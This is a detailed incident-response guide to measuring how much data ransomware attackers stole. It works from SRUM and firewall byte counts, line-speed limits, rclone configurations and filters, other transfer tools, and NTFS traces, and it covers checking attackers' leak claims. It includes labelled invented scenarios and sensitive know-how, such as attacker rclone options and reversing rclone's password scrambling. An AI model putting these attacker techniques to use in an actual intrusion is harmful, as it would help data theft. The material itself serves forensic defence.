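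SRUM doesn't record where a program sent data, so an investigator can't tell from SRUM alone whether the data went to the internet or to another machine in the same office. This can lead to double counting. If attackers use Rclone on a PC to steal 100 GB from a file server, the server sends 100 GB to the PC, and the PC sends 100 GB to the attackers. Adding up the bytes sent by both machines gives 200 GB, twice the amount stolen.

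It's also unclear which program SRUM attributes internal file-share traffic to. *Evidence of Execution* says the bytes should appear under Explorer, the program people use to copy files. That may be wrong, because the core of Windows handles file sharing on behalf of other programs, and Windows' own monitoring tools generally show that traffic under "System". Afonin's 2025 article says that SRUM doesn't record local connections, but doesn't explain whether that includes connections to other machines on the same network. None of these guides describes testing how SRUM records file-share traffic.

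To find out where SRUM records bytes copied to a shared folder, an investigator can copy a file of known size to one from a clean machine with the same build of Windows, then check the next hourly entry. The test takes little more than an hour. Without it, a large total under "System" or Explorer is weak evidence of an upload. A large total under Rclone is much stronger evidence, but Rclone can also copy files between internal machines.

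### Comparing the two counts

The firewall can supply the destinations that SRUM lacks, so Sanchez is right to recommend using SRUM to complement logs, not replace them, in *Use This Windows Feature To Help Track a Hackers’ Moves*. Investigators need to convert both records to the same time zone before comparing the counts, because SRUM uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and many firewalls use local time. In ogmini's test on the US East Coast, the SRUM entry for an upload at 14:14 was timestamped 19:23. The time zone accounted for five hours of that difference, and the other nine minutes were the wait for the next SRUM entry.

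Suppose the SRUM database on the finance PC from the invented log has entries for a program called "backupsvc.exe" at 01:43, 02:43, 03:43 and 04:43 local time, after conversion, with 21, 37, 37 and 31 GB sent. The total is 126 GB, compared with 128 GB on the firewall. Comparing the counts hour by hour would produce false mismatches, because SRUM's hours start at 43 minutes past and the firewall records traffic by session. It is better to compare totals over a period that starts before the upload and ends after it.

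If the PC had lost power at 04:41, the last entry would probably be missing and SRUM would show only 95 GB, compared with the firewall's 128 GB. Most of the 33 GB gap would match what the firewall recorded after 03:43, so the investigator would have good reason to trust the higher figure.

| Mismatch | Common explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall up to about 5% higher | Packet headers, repeated packets | Usually nothing |
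| Firewall much higher | SRUM lost its last hour, or someone added running totals together | Time of SRUM's last entry, session numbers |
| SRUM much higher | Copying between internal machines, a second route out, or sessions still open | Network names in SRUM, the firewall's table of open sessions |
| Upload in SRUM only | Wi-Fi or a mobile connection, or no logging of outbound traffic | Interface type in SRUM, ordinary web browsing in the firewall log |
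| Upload on the firewall only | The sender doesn't run Windows, or someone restored its disk | Which machine had that address at the time |
| One figure about 8 times the other | Bits mistaken for bytes | Units in both tools |
| One figure about 1,000 times the other | Sampled traffic that nobody scaled up | Router's sampling rate |

The address check in the fifth row is needed because office networks often assign addresses to machines for only a few hours or days. The address that uploaded 128 GB on Saturday may belong to a different PC by Monday. The server that assigns the addresses usually logs these assignments.

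Close agreement between the firewall and SRUM counts is good evidence for the size of that upload. It doesn't rule out another upload from a machine or over an internet connection that neither source covered.

### The most a line can carry

When a counter is missing, the speed of the internet line still sets a limit on what could have left:

maximum bytes = link speed in bits per second × duration in seconds ÷ 8

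In nine hours, a 200-megabit-per-second line can send at most 200,000,000 × 32,400 ÷ 8 = 810,000,000,000 bytes, or 810 GB. The attackers could have sent more only if they used a second line.

The speed in the formula has to be the upload speed. Many business lines upload much more slowly than they download. A line that downloads at 200 megabits per second but uploads at 20 can send at most 81 GB in nine hours. A slow connection inside the building can lower the limit further for a single machine.

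The 810 GB limit applies to traffic, including about 3% for packet headers, and the original files could be larger. If the attackers' archives were half the size of the originals, they could steal about 1.6 TB of files in the same nine hours. A ransomware group that claims 1.2 TB after a nine-hour upload could therefore be telling the truth.

The formula can also give the time a claimed theft would have taken. The FBI's upper figure for Gunra was tens of terabytes. Sending just 10 TB at 200 megabits per second takes 111 hours, or 14 of that group's eight-hour nights. A theft of that size would require a faster line or for the attackers to stay in the network for a long time, and investigators can check for both. At the British Library, if the 440 GB that its internet provider saw had left within an hour, the line must have averaged about 980 megabits per second. That rate would be impossible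 on most small companies' lines but is plausible for a large institution.

Over long periods, the limit is often too high to be useful. In the previous section's invented attack, the company had no firewall or server records for the first 36 hours. At 200 megabits per second, up to 3.24 TB could have left in that time. The internet provider's usage graph, which shows how much of the line's capacity was used, could lower this limit a great deal. If outgoing traffic averaged 15 megabits per second over those 36 hours, 243 GB left by that line, including everything the staff sent.

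## Reconstructing the transfer from rclone and similar tools

Byte counters show how much data a machine sent but not which files. When attackers use Rclone, the settings and commands they leave behind can show which folders they chose and where they sent them. If the victim has a backup of those folders, investigators can use it to work out how much data the attackers selected, even without byte counters.

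### What the configuration file contains

Rclone normally keeps the login details for its storage in a text file, rclone.conf. Rclone's *Usage*, the program's manual, describes the format. Each storage account has its own section, which starts with a name in square brackets and continues with one setting per line. An invented example for a rented server:

```
[remote]
type = sftp
host = 203.0.113.40
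port = 443
user = backup7
pass = (scrambled password)
```

The "type" line gives the kind of storage, in this case SFTP, which transfers files over an encrypted connection. For a Mega account it would be "mega", and the "user" line would contain an email address. NCC Group recovered a file of that kind in a real case. Investigators can use these details to find the matching sessions in the firewall log and identify the company that hosts the storage.

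The file doesn't list what Rclone copied or how much, or show whether an upload started or succeeded. Its creation date shows roughly when the attackers set up the account. Services such as Google Drive use temporary access tokens, and Rclone rewrites the file when it renews one, so the modification date may be close to the time of a later use.

If the remote's type is "compress", Rclone compresses files as it sends them, so the firewall will count fewer bytes than the files take up on disk.

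Rclone looks for its configuration file first in the folder that holds the program, then in AppData\Roaming\rclone and a few other places in the user's profile. Attackers can store the file elsewhere, protect it with a password, keep the configuration only in memory, or skip it and type the login details into the command. A missing file therefore doesn't show that Rclone never ran.

### Commands, scripts and logs

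The command that started the upload is more useful because it includes the source folder. Investigators may find it in a script, in memory, in the victim's security software or in Windows' log of program launches, which omits the command by default. In the simplest cases NCC Group saw, the attackers used Rclone to copy an entire drive, such as E:.

Other commands include options that narrow the selection or limit the upload.

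| Option | Effect | What it adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| --include-from include.txt | Copies only files that match the patterns in a list | Narrows the selection |
| --max-age 2y | Copies only files modified in the last two years | Narrows the selection |
| --max-size 100M | Skips files larger than 100 MiB | Narrows the selection |
| --max-transfer 50G | Stops the run at 50 GiB | Upper bound for that run |
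| --bwlimit 5M | Limits the speed to 5 MiB per second | Upper bound, if the duration is known |
| --ignore-existing | Skips files already in the attackers' storage | A second run adds only new files |
| --dry-run | Lists what Rclone would copy but sends nothing | That run stole nothing |

Rclone's speed limit is in bytes, so 5 MiB per second is about 42 megabits per second. At that speed, one copy of Rclone could send at most 170 GB in nine hours, compared with the 810 GB calculated in the previous section for a 200-megabit line. Two copies running at once could send up to 340 GB.

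Attackers do use this option. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (Hirano and Kobayashi, 2025) describes and tests a command that includes it, taken from the leaked manual of the Conti ransomware group. Hirano and Kobayashi uploaded data to Mega with different settings and counted the packets over 30 seconds. The speed limit affected the packet count much more than the number of simultaneous transfers did, so the number of transfers is a poor basis for estimating volume.

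The Conti command also includes "-q", which restricts Rclone's output to error messages. Even without it, Rclone doesn't save a log file by default. Ndong (2023), in *Legitimate exfiltration tools*, ran Rclone on a Windows test machine with standard logging and found evidence that it had run, but nothing that identified the files it had copied.

Attackers sometimes turn on Rclone's logging, perhaps to check that their script works. With the "-v" option and a log file, Rclone records the name of each file it transfers and, once a minute, a running total of the bytes sent. Its JSON log format adds the size of each completed file. Such a log is probably the best evidence of a transfer that can be found on a victim's machine, because it shows which files finished transferring and which failed.

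### Calculating the selected volume

Investigators can use Rclone to apply the attackers' filters to a backup. According to Rclone's *Filtering, includes and excludes*, the same filters work with the "size" command, which counts files and adds up their sizes without copying anything.

Suppose investigators recover a script that ran at 22:00 on Saturday 13 June 2026. It copied the folder E:\Finance with a list of file types, a maximum age of two years and a speed limit of 5M. They restore Friday night's backup of that folder to drive R: on a clean machine, and run:

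```
rclone size "R:\Finance" --include-from include.txt --max-age 2024-06-13T22:00:00
```

They have replaced "2y" with a fixed date because Rclone counts the age back from when the command runs. If they ran the original filter in August, it would leave out about two months of files that the attackers selected. The restored files must also have their original modification dates, because the filter would select all of them if the restore gave every file a new date.

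The results of this invented example narrow with each filter:

| Selection | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole folder | 410,000 | 620 GB |
| Files of the listed types | 236,000 | 310 GB |
| Of those, modified in the two years before the theft | 88,000 | 140 GB |

So the attackers selected about 140 GB, which rclone would display as about 130 GiB. Sending that much at the speed limit would take about seven hours and 25 minutes, but the firewall recorded a single 97 GB session from 22:00 to 03:00. Five hours at the limit is 94 GB, or about 97 GB with packet headers, which matches the firewall's figure. The upload therefore stopped about two-thirds of the way through.

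They don't show which two-thirds of the data was taken. Rclone checks eight files at a time by default, and its manual describes the resulting order as "somewhat random". Without a log, the company would have to treat all 88,000 files as possibly stolen, even though it knows that roughly a third of the data never left.

If no backup exists, investigators can apply the filters to a surviving list of files, such as the disk's master file table. They need to take more care if the table was copied after the encryption, because ransomware usually changes files' names and modification dates.

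### Where the calculation goes wrong

The backup is never an exact copy of the folder at the time of the theft. Staff may have added or deleted files between the backup and the theft. Comparing two successive nightly backups shows how much the folder normally changes in a day. If that is 2 GB, a one-day-old backup adds little error to a 140 GB estimate, but a three-month-old one could make the estimate badly wrong.

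Rclone's filters are case-sensitive unless the attackers add an option to ignore case. The pattern "*.pdf" matches "invoice.pdf" but not "INVOICE.PDF", and some scanners and older programs save files with names in capital letters. A Windows Explorer search would find both files, so it could overstate how much data the attackers selected. Running the attackers' own command avoids this error.

Some selected files may have failed to upload, because Windows may block Rclone from reading a file that another program has open, such as a mail database. Windows can record a program's exit code if administrators enabled that logging. A code of 0 means Rclone finished without errors, though it normally also returns 0 when it had nothing to copy. Code 8 means it stopped at a size limit, and code 10 means it stopped at a time limit.

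Repeated attempts can make the byte count larger than the amount of data stolen. Rclone makes up to three attempts at a copying job by default. It skips files it has already copied, but may send a failed file again from the beginning. If a 20 GB mail archive fails at 19 GB on all three attempts, the firewall counts 57 GB, and the attackers may not have a complete copy. When Rclone uploads over SFTP, recent versions give each file a temporary name until it is complete, and delete the partial file if the upload fails.

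When attackers run the same rclone command on two nights, the second run normally sends only new and changed files, so an investigator who adds the two selections together will count most of the files twice. The total size of the selected files is best treated as an estimate of how much the attackers wanted, and as an estimate of how much they got only when a byte count or a log supports it.

### A RansomHub attack in November 2024

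The DFIR Report's *Hide Your RDP* (2025) describes an attack in which several of these traces survived. The attackers got in by guessing passwords on a remote-desktop server open to the internet. They stole the data at the start of the third day and encrypted the network about 118 hours after getting in.

The attackers put Rclone on several file servers along with three helper files. One script, nocmd.vbs, started another, rcl.bat, from a folder named after the backup software Veeam. The second script contained the Rclone command, which used include.txt to select 14 file types, including Word documents, PDFs, images and mail archives. These files showed what the attackers wanted to copy but not whether any data had left the network.

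Zeek, a program that records network sessions, provided the evidence that data left. While Rclone was running, the servers connected to an outside address on port 443, which websites normally use, but the traffic was SFTP. The investigators added up the bytes sent to outside addresses over SSH, the protocol that SFTP runs on, and got 2.03 GB in about 40 minutes, an average of 6.8 megabits per second.

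About 20 hours later, the attackers returned to the file servers to delete the Rclone files, and the ransomware later cleared the Windows event logs. Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, had no record of anyone creating an Rclone configuration file. But the investigators proved that the file had existed by finding traces of it in the master file table and other file-system records that they extracted from memory.

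An estimate based on the filter list alone would probably have been much larger. Ordinary office documents on several file servers usually add up to far more than 2 GB, and a single mail database can exceed that. Either the source folder was small or many of the selected files were never transferred. Either way, the Zeek total is good evidence of the volume sent over SFTP.

### Traces from other tools

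Attackers use many other programs, and Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools extraordinary crimes the ransomware exfiltration playbook* finds no forensic signature common to them all. Some leave detailed logs and databases, while a PowerShell script may leave almost nothing on the disk. Renaming a program often doesn't change the files it creates, so those files can also help identify a renamed tool.

| Tool | Records individual files by default? | Useful traces |
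|---|---|---|
| Rclone | No | Storage type, account or address |
| WinSCP | No | Last local folder, remote address, username |
| FileZilla | Not completed transfers | Recent servers, saved sites, transfers still waiting |
| Megatools | No | Evidence that it ran |
| MEGAsync | Yes | Names, sizes and times of files in the Mega account |
| GoodSync | Yes | Time, source, destination and size of each file |
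| FreeFileSync | Yes | Names of copied files, total size |
| Restic | Not on the victim's machine | Scripts, lists of files to copy, storage keys |
| Azure Storage Explorer | Yes | Success or failure of each file |

The entries for WinSCP, Megatools, GoodSync and FreeFileSync come from Ndong's 2023 tests, and newer versions may behave differently. WinSCP can write a log with the name and size of every file, but Ndong thinks attackers are unlikely to enable it. The evidence for FileZilla is thinner, mainly a list of file locations in notes by the analyst nk0. Huntress, a security company, saw attackers use FileZilla to send archives through a separate component, fzsftp.exe. An investigator who searches SRUM only for "filezilla.exe" could miss that upload.

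Azure Storage Explorer is Microsoft's program for managing files in its Azure cloud, and it transfers them with another Microsoft tool, AzCopy. The security firm modePUSH found ransomware groups using Storage Explorer to steal data. SC Media reported that the program's default logging produced a file detailing what they took. GBHackers advises investigators to look for the entries UPLOADSUCCESSFUL and UPLOADFAILED, which show whether each file was transferred.

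Varonis' *Copy, Paste, Ransom* describes ransomware groups using AzCopy to send stolen data. According to Rankiteo's summary of that research, *Varonis Threat Labs*, some deleted AzCopy's log folder afterwards. They also selected files by modification date and limited the upload speed. If the command survives, investigators can use the date filter and speed limit as they would Rclone's, except that AzCopy's speed limit is in megabits per second.

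### Finding the data in the attackers' storage

MEGAsync's database covers the whole Mega account, including files uploaded from other machines. NVISO's *MEGAsync Forensics and Intrusion Attribution* (2024) describes a case in which the program's logs on a client's machine showed no theft, but the investigators worried that the logs were incomplete. The database on that machine contained none of the client's files either, which supported the conclusion that MEGAsync hadn't uploaded any. It did list files from other organisations, and the LockBit ransomware group had named several of those organisations on its leak site.

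Cyber Centaurs (2026), a Florida forensics firm, retrieved stolen data from storage that the INC ransomware group used. The firm was investigating an attack on one American company and reported that the attackers had left behind scripts for Restic, a legitimate backup program that encrypts data before uploading it. The scripts contained the storage address, the access keys and the password for the encrypted backups. The firm wrote a program that tried a list of likely backup locations with settings like those in the scripts, and found data from 12 other American organisations.

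The attackers hadn't used Restic to steal from the original client, so the discovery didn't measure that client's loss. For a victim whose data is in such a backup, though, the names and sizes of the original files would be much better evidence than a byte count. Restic stores duplicate data only once, so a backup can take up much less space than the original files.

INC seems to have kept using the method after Cyber Centaurs published its account in January 2026. SecuriTricks' *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) summarises a Huntress investigation of an INC attack on 25 February, in which the attackers again used Restic under the name "winupdate.exe". Similar scripts may therefore turn up in later cases.

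### Who may use the recovered credentials

Investigators who find an Rclone configuration file can often use it to log in to the attackers' account. Rclone scrambles the passwords in the file only to stop people from reading them by accident, and it can reverse the scrambling, according to its documentation. It stores access tokens unscrambled.

Logging in to the attacker's storage may be illegal even if the credentials work. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and neither has a general exception for victims looking for their own data. The storage may also be in a third country with its own laws. A company should get legal advice before anyone tries the credentials, even for read-only access.

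Cyber Centaurs describes its work as lawful, and as "forensic enumeration, not intrusion", because it didn't exploit a flaw or alter the storage. But access can be unauthorised even if no flaw is exploited. In its detailed account, the firm coordinated with police after it had decrypted and saved the backups, while in an earlier account it did so during the recovery. The firm doesn't explain in either account who authorised the access, so the case doesn't give other firms permission to do the same.

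Logging in may also alert the attackers, who could move the data or publish it early, and it may expose the investigators to other victims' personal information.

It is safer to save the configuration file unchanged and give it to the police on the first day, along with the upload times and the company's IP addresses. The company can also report the account to the storage provider and ask it to preserve the records. Providers generally won't hand over the contents of someone else's account without a legal order, but the police can seek one. In the US, the police can require the provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they do so.

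Investigators need to act quickly because the stolen data may not stay in the Mega account for long. The Conti manual instructed attackers to copy stolen files from Mega to their own server. If they then empty the account, Mega's upload records may be the only evidence left on the receiving end of how much was stolen. Those records could show the number and size of uploads from the victim's IP address, which would distinguish them from other victims' uploads. Mega can't read the files' names or contents because they are encrypted before they reach its servers, but police with both Mega's records and the recovered password may be able to.

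## Identifying which files were taken

A byte total rarely identifies individual files, because many different sets of files add up to the same 97 GB. A log of every file the attackers opened would be the most direct source of names, but Windows doesn't keep one by default. Microsoft's *Audit Policy Recommendations*, which covers versions up to Windows Server 2022, lists no default setting for any kind of file-access logging. Even with this logging turned on, Windows records access only to files and folders marked for auditing, according to Microsoft's *Audit File System*.

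A separate setting covers shared folders and doesn't require any marking. When it is on, Windows logs event 5145 each time someone accesses a file on a share, including details such as the address of their computer, according to Microsoft's *Audit Detailed File Share*. Few companies turn either setting on. Investigators may be more likely to find file access logs on US military systems, because a defence security rule reproduced in EventSentry's *Windows Server 2025 must be configured to audit file system successes* requires administrators to log successful file access.

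A file-access log shows that a file was opened but doesn't prove it was copied, although an account that opens 20,000 files in ten minutes is almost certainly not being used to read them. Cloud services keep better records. IBM notes that SharePoint and OneDrive log each download, but not what happens to the file afterward.

### Why the source machine shows so little

Copying a file changes almost nothing on the disk it came from. Grier (2011), in *Detecting data theft using stochastic forensics*, found that Windows XP didn't update a file's last-access time when someone copied it, but did update the access times of folders, because Windows has to list a folder's contents before copying them. In ordinary use, some subfolders go untouched for months. After someone copies a whole folder, none of its subfolders has an access time earlier than the copying, and many have times that match it.

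Grier used this pattern in a real investigation of a folder with about 6,000 subfolders, and found signs of copying about 50 days earlier, within the suspected period. The same test flagged a second folder, but that copying turned out to be authorised. File searches and virus scans can produce similar patterns. The method is unlikely to work on most file servers today, because Windows disables last-access times on servers whenever it manages the setting itself, according to Microsoft's *[MS-FSA]: File System Algorithms* (2022).

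Most of the evidence comes from the machine where the attackers staged the data, because every copy they made there created a new file. If they ran Rclone directly on the file server, there are no staged copies, and investigators have to rely on the attackers' commands and filters.

IBM's X-Force responders simulated a theft with staging. Their attacker took 5,000 files from a company share, compressed them into archives and deleted them. The results depend on the attacker first copying the files to the machine IBM examined. If the attacker had compressed them directly from the share, the archives would have been the only new files on that machine.

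### Leftover entries in the master file table

A deleted file's leftover entry in the master file table holds its name, size and dates, along with a pointer to its parent folder, as Portland State University's *NTFS Analysis* explains. Investigators can rebuild the file's path by following these pointers from folder to folder, unless Windows has reused one of the folders' entries.

In IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details*, the responders recovered about 2,000 of the 5,000 names from such entries, along with their timestamps. Full paths were harder to rebuild because the attacker had deleted the folders too. This 40% recovery rate comes from a single demonstration, and IBM doesn't report how much the machine was used before the responders imaged its disk. An investigator who finds 2,000 names in a real case can't assume the attackers staged 5,000 files.

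New files gradually overwrite the leftover entries. Ransomware often leaves a ransom note in every folder, and each note needs its own entry. On a disk with 20,000 folders, the notes alone could overwrite all 5,000 leftover entries.

On solid-state drives, a deleted file's entry in the file table often outlasts the file's contents. The drive may erase the contents within minutes, but the file table never releases its own space, according to Microsoft's *Master File Table (Local File Systems)*. Investigators may then have a good list of file names and sizes but no documents to read.

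File dates help distinguish staged copies from files that were already on the machine. A copied file normally keeps its old modification date but gets a new creation date. If thousands of documents last modified in 2023 have creation times between 01:00 and 02:00 on the night of the attack, they are probably a staged batch. Velociraptor's *NTFS Analysis*, part of the manual for a free forensic program, warns that attackers sometimes change file times, and that programs like 7-Zip reset them when unpacking an archive. It also describes searching the unused space in each folder's index (the list of its files) for old entries, which can supply names no longer in the file table.

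A rebuilt path usually leads to the attackers' staging folder, such as C:\Temp\out, rather than the file's original location. To find the original location, investigators can compare each file's name, size and modification date with a backup of the server. The name alone is often not enough, since a company may have hundreds of files called "invoice.pdf".

### The two journals

The change journal on the staging machine records when each copy was created and deleted. According to NtDoc's *USN_RECORD_V3*, each record includes the file's name, the time, the reason for the entry and a reference to the parent folder, but not the file's size or full path. Microsoft's *Change Journal Records* explains that the journal logs only that a file changed and why. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the journal on the file server won't show which files the attackers copied from that server.

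Responders at CyberCX have used the journal to rebuild the full paths of deleted files after attackers cleaned up. However, Velociraptor's *Carving $USN journal entries* (2021) warns that the path its tool shows for a deleted file may not match the name in the journal record. This can happen when Windows has reused the deleted file's table entry for another file, so the name in the record is the one to trust.

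Encryption often fills the journal with new entries, but older ones may still be elsewhere on the disk. Velociraptor can search the whole disk for them, though the search is slow and depends on luck. It has found entries from several months before the journal's normal range.

The other journal, $LogFile, helps Windows repair the disk's structure after a crash. It can contain parts of file table entries, including names, sizes and times, but new entries quickly replace old ones. According to an estimate in the Google Code documentation for a program that reads $LogFile, the journal holds only a few hours of history on a busy system drive, and more on a secondary disk. Investigators are therefore more likely to find useful entries if the attackers staged the data on a second drive.

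### Archives, passwords and tool output

A recovered archive is the best evidence of what the attackers staged, because it contains the files themselves. If the archive's file table entry survives, investigators can use it to locate the contents on the disk. Otherwise they can try file carving, which searches free space for the byte patterns that mark the start of a known file type. Carving works poorly on large archives because Windows often stores them in many separate pieces.

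Attackers usually protect archives with a password, which may still be in memory if they typed it into a command. In IBM's *Memory forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details*, responders found the simulated attacker's password, "findme111", this way. If responders can also recover the archive, they can open it with the password and get an exact list of its contents. IBM considers this the most accurate way to determine which files were staged.

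Investigators can sometimes list the files in an encrypted archive without its password. Ordinary ZIP encryption hides the contents of files but not their names and sizes, whereas the 7z and RAR formats can hide the names too. A ZIP archive stores its file list at the end, so even a fragment can be useful if it includes that part.

Compression and copying programs also print progress messages, and parts of these can survive on the disk. IBM's responders searched the free space for the address of the server that held the share, and found part of a list of files being transferred from it. Searching the disk for names from that list led them to the leftover file table entries. They also found 7-Zip output, with file names, locations and sizes, inside the file table, where Windows stores the contents of very small files.

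### What 80,000 matches in memory mean

IBM's responders also searched the machine's memory for relevant file names and got more than 80,000 matches, although the attacker had copied only 5,000 files. Some names appeared more than ten times. A single file can leave its name in a command's output, a program's working memory and the copy of the file table that Windows keeps in memory, and a text search counts each occurrence separately.

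The total averages 16 matches per file, but that doesn't mean all 5,000 names were found. If 500 names had appeared 160 times each, the total would be the same. IBM doesn't report how many different names it found.

Removing duplicate names helps, but it can make the count too low. If 30 folders each contain a "report.docx", only one entry remains for the 30 files. Full paths solve this problem, and the responders found some paths in memory that they couldn't recover from the disk.

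| Source | Names | Paths | Sizes | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover file table entries | Yes | Often incomplete | Yes | Yes |
| Change journal | Yes | Rebuilt from folder references | No | Yes |
| $LogFile | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Recovered archive | Yes | Yes, as stored in the archive | Yes | Usually |
| Fragments of tool output | Yes | Often | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |
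| Text in memory | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

### Accessed, staged and sent

A file name found on a machine doesn't prove that the file left it, or even that the file was ever there. Opening a shared folder loads its file names into memory without copying the files. The transfer list that IBM found in free space is stronger evidence, but IBM says only that the data likely reached that machine.

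It helps to keep separate records of the files that the attackers accessed (opened), staged (copied or added to an archive) and sent. To show that the attackers sent a file, investigators need evidence of a transfer, such as a log from the upload tool or a count of bytes sent that matches the size of the archives.

In an invented case, a file server's log shows that the attackers' account opened 60,000 files. Leftover entries on a PC show 22,000 staged copies and three deleted archives of 40, 40 and 25 GB. The firewall recorded an 83 GB upload from that PC, or about 80 GB without packet headers. The two larger archives total 80 GB and no other combination comes close, so the attackers probably sent only those two. If investigators can recover the archives' file lists, they can tell which of the 22,000 files were probably taken and which were only staged.

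The match would be less convincing if the attackers had made 50 small archives, because many combinations could add up to 80 GB. The attackers could also have sent the third archive out by a route that the firewall didn't cover.

### Choosing what to treat as taken

Investigators often finish with only a partial list of file names, and the company has to decide what to assume about the other files. Suppose the attackers' account could open 900,000 files, and the investigators recover the names of 2,100 staged files. Of these, 2,000 match files in a personnel folder that holds 5,200, and the other 100 are scattered around the network.

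The company could limit its count to the 2,100 files. It has evidence for each one, so it can defend the list to a regulator and start warning people immediately. But the list depends on which traces survived. In IBM's test, a company that relied only on the names from the file table would have missed about 3,000 of the 5,000 files.

Adding the rest of the personnel folder brings the total to 5,300. Including the whole folder is reasonable when the recovered names are spread across all its subfolders, because attackers often copy whole folders. If they filtered the files, however, this total would overstate the theft. Investigators can check for filtering by looking for file types that are in the folder but missing from the recovered names. If 10% of the folder's files are videos and the attackers took everything, the chance of finding no videos among 50 names that survived at random is 0.9⁵⁰,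 or about 0.5%. The real chance is somewhat higher because Windows tends to overwrite neighbouring entries together, but with 2,000 names and no videos, the attackers almost certainly left the videos out.

The company could instead treat all 900,000 files as taken. This is the safest assumption for the people whose data is in them, and it may be the only defensible one if the attackers wiped the staging machine. It may be quick and cheap for a small business with one shared drive, but for a large organisation it can mean reviewing millions of documents and alarming people whose data was never taken. A byte count may show that the assumption is false without identifying which files were not taken. If the attackers could reach 20 TB and sent at most 97 GB, they took at most about 0.5% of the data, or perhaps 1% if compression halved the files, but any particular file could be among those taken.

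The attack on the British Library shows why one rule may not suit a whole network. The attackers copied some sections of the network drives in full, and assuming that whole folders were taken would have worked well there. They also used keywords to find and take files from many other places, including drives that staff were allowed to use for personal purposes. For those places, the same assumption would have added many files that the attackers never took, while counting only confirmed files would have missed some that they did take. Investigators could do better by running the same keyword search on a backup, if they knew the keywords.

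The 22 databases needed separate treatment because the attackers had created the stolen backup copies themselves. The Library believed that the customer databases among them were extracts for marketing lists, which probably held contact details but no bank details. It also had grounds to exclude customers' card data, because its rules barred that data from the network and it scanned regularly to enforce them. The same applied to its unedited electoral roll database, which it believed stronger encryption had protected.

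## Checking attackers' claims, file listings and samples

If a company has only a partial list of stolen files, the attackers may offer a longer one, because they usually want to show that they have something worth paying for. CISA's *Karakurt Data Extortion Group*, a joint US government advisory, describes a group that stole data without encrypting anything. Karakurt stated in its ransom note how many gigabytes it had taken. It sent victims who negotiated what the advisory calls "proof of life", such as screenshots of file trees (listings of folders and their files) or copies of stolen files.

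Karakurt sometimes claimed to have stolen far more data than the compromised systems could store, or data that didn't belong to the victim.

| What the attackers offer | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed volume | Nothing by itself | Whether any theft took place |
| File listing | They saw those file names | Whether they copied the files |
| Sample | They hold those files | What else they hold, and where they got it |
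| Staged releases | They hold everything published so far | How much they have kept back |

A file listing does not prove that attackers stole the files. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* that attackers can fairly easily get a file tree without taking the files. A single Windows command lists everything on a drive.

A sample sets only a lower bound on the amount stolen, and usually a tiny one. This also applies when the victim is a ransomware group. In May 2026 someone offered to sell the internal data of a group called The Gentlemen for $10,000. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained about 44.4 MB of it, while a screenshot from the seller showed 16.22 GB. The researchers think the larger figure is probably the full set, but they obtained only about 0.3% of that amount,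 and the evidence for the rest is the screenshot.

### How often the claims are false

Nobody has reliably measured how often attackers misstate whether they stole data. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues examined 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or handled by an incident-response company. In 50.4% of the attacks, they couldn't tell whether the attackers had stolen data, even after checking for later leaks. They found some attackers who claimed thefts that probably hadn't happened, and others who stole data without mentioning it.

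In four of the six cases the researchers describe in detail, the ransom note claimed that data had been stolen, but the attackers offered no proof and the victims didn't believe them. No data from those four cases appeared on a leak site. The attackers may have been bluffing, but the absence of a leak doesn't prove it. Police officers told the researchers that some groups publish only large organisations' data, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims.

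Records that a hacker took from the LockBit group in 2025 also show why the absence of a leak is weak evidence. The security company Forescout reviewed 20 attacks from those records. In five, the attackers gave up without publishing anything, even though the victim had stopped replying and hadn't paid.

A few groups invent all their claims. One group, 0APT, appeared on 28 January 2026 and listed more than 200 victims within about a week. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP*, two of these supposed victims investigated thoroughly and found no intrusion. The group's "file trees" were text files of more than 20 GB, while GuidePoint would expect less than 10 MB. At about 100 bytes per line, a 20 GB listing would name about 200 million files.

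The downloads were fake too. *How 0APT is using random noise to fake a ransomware empire* says the site probably sent an endless stream of random bits, which look like an encrypted file, along with a false file size. Halcyon (2026), a company that sells ransomware protection, also found empty files. The samples appeared to be fabricated as well, according to the security company ZeroFox. ThaiCERT's *Infighting in the Ransomware Scene* (2026) reports that a rival group later broke into 0APT's site and revealed that its list of over 190 victims was invented.

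### Matching files to the victim's records

The first check is to compare the file names and sizes in the attackers' listing with a backup, as investigators do with file names they recover themselves. A few mismatches are normal, but if hardly anything matches, the listing is either invented or from somewhere else.

Investigators can also compare the hashes of sample files with those of the company's backup copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical for all practical purposes. A different hash may only mean that someone edited the file after the backup, so it's worth checking other backups before calling a sample fake. A match is evidence of theft only if the file was private, because anyone could have downloaded a public file, such as a brochure, from the company's website.

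The modification dates in a file listing can show when the attackers made the listing or copied the files it describes. Suppose the newest file was saved at 18:40 on Friday, and the listing gives the old size of a budget that staff changed at 09:15 on Saturday. The attackers must have made the listing or copied the files between those times, so an upload at 22:00 on Friday would fit. If the newest file is two years old, the material probably comes from an earlier breach, unless the attackers took an archive that nobody had changed since.

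Investigators also need to find which machines held the files. Kroll recommends giving them a data map, a record of where the company keeps its sensitive information, so that they can trace the files the attackers claim to have. If a sample contains files that existed on only one server, and investigators find no record of an upload from that server, they have probably missed one of the ways data left the network.

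Genuine files may still come from a different theft. Karakurt extorted companies that other groups had already attacked, probably using data it had bought or otherwise obtained from those groups. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on Klue, a software company, in which the attackers stole customer records belonging to many of its clients. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples. A client that received one of those samples could search its own network for months without finding the theft.

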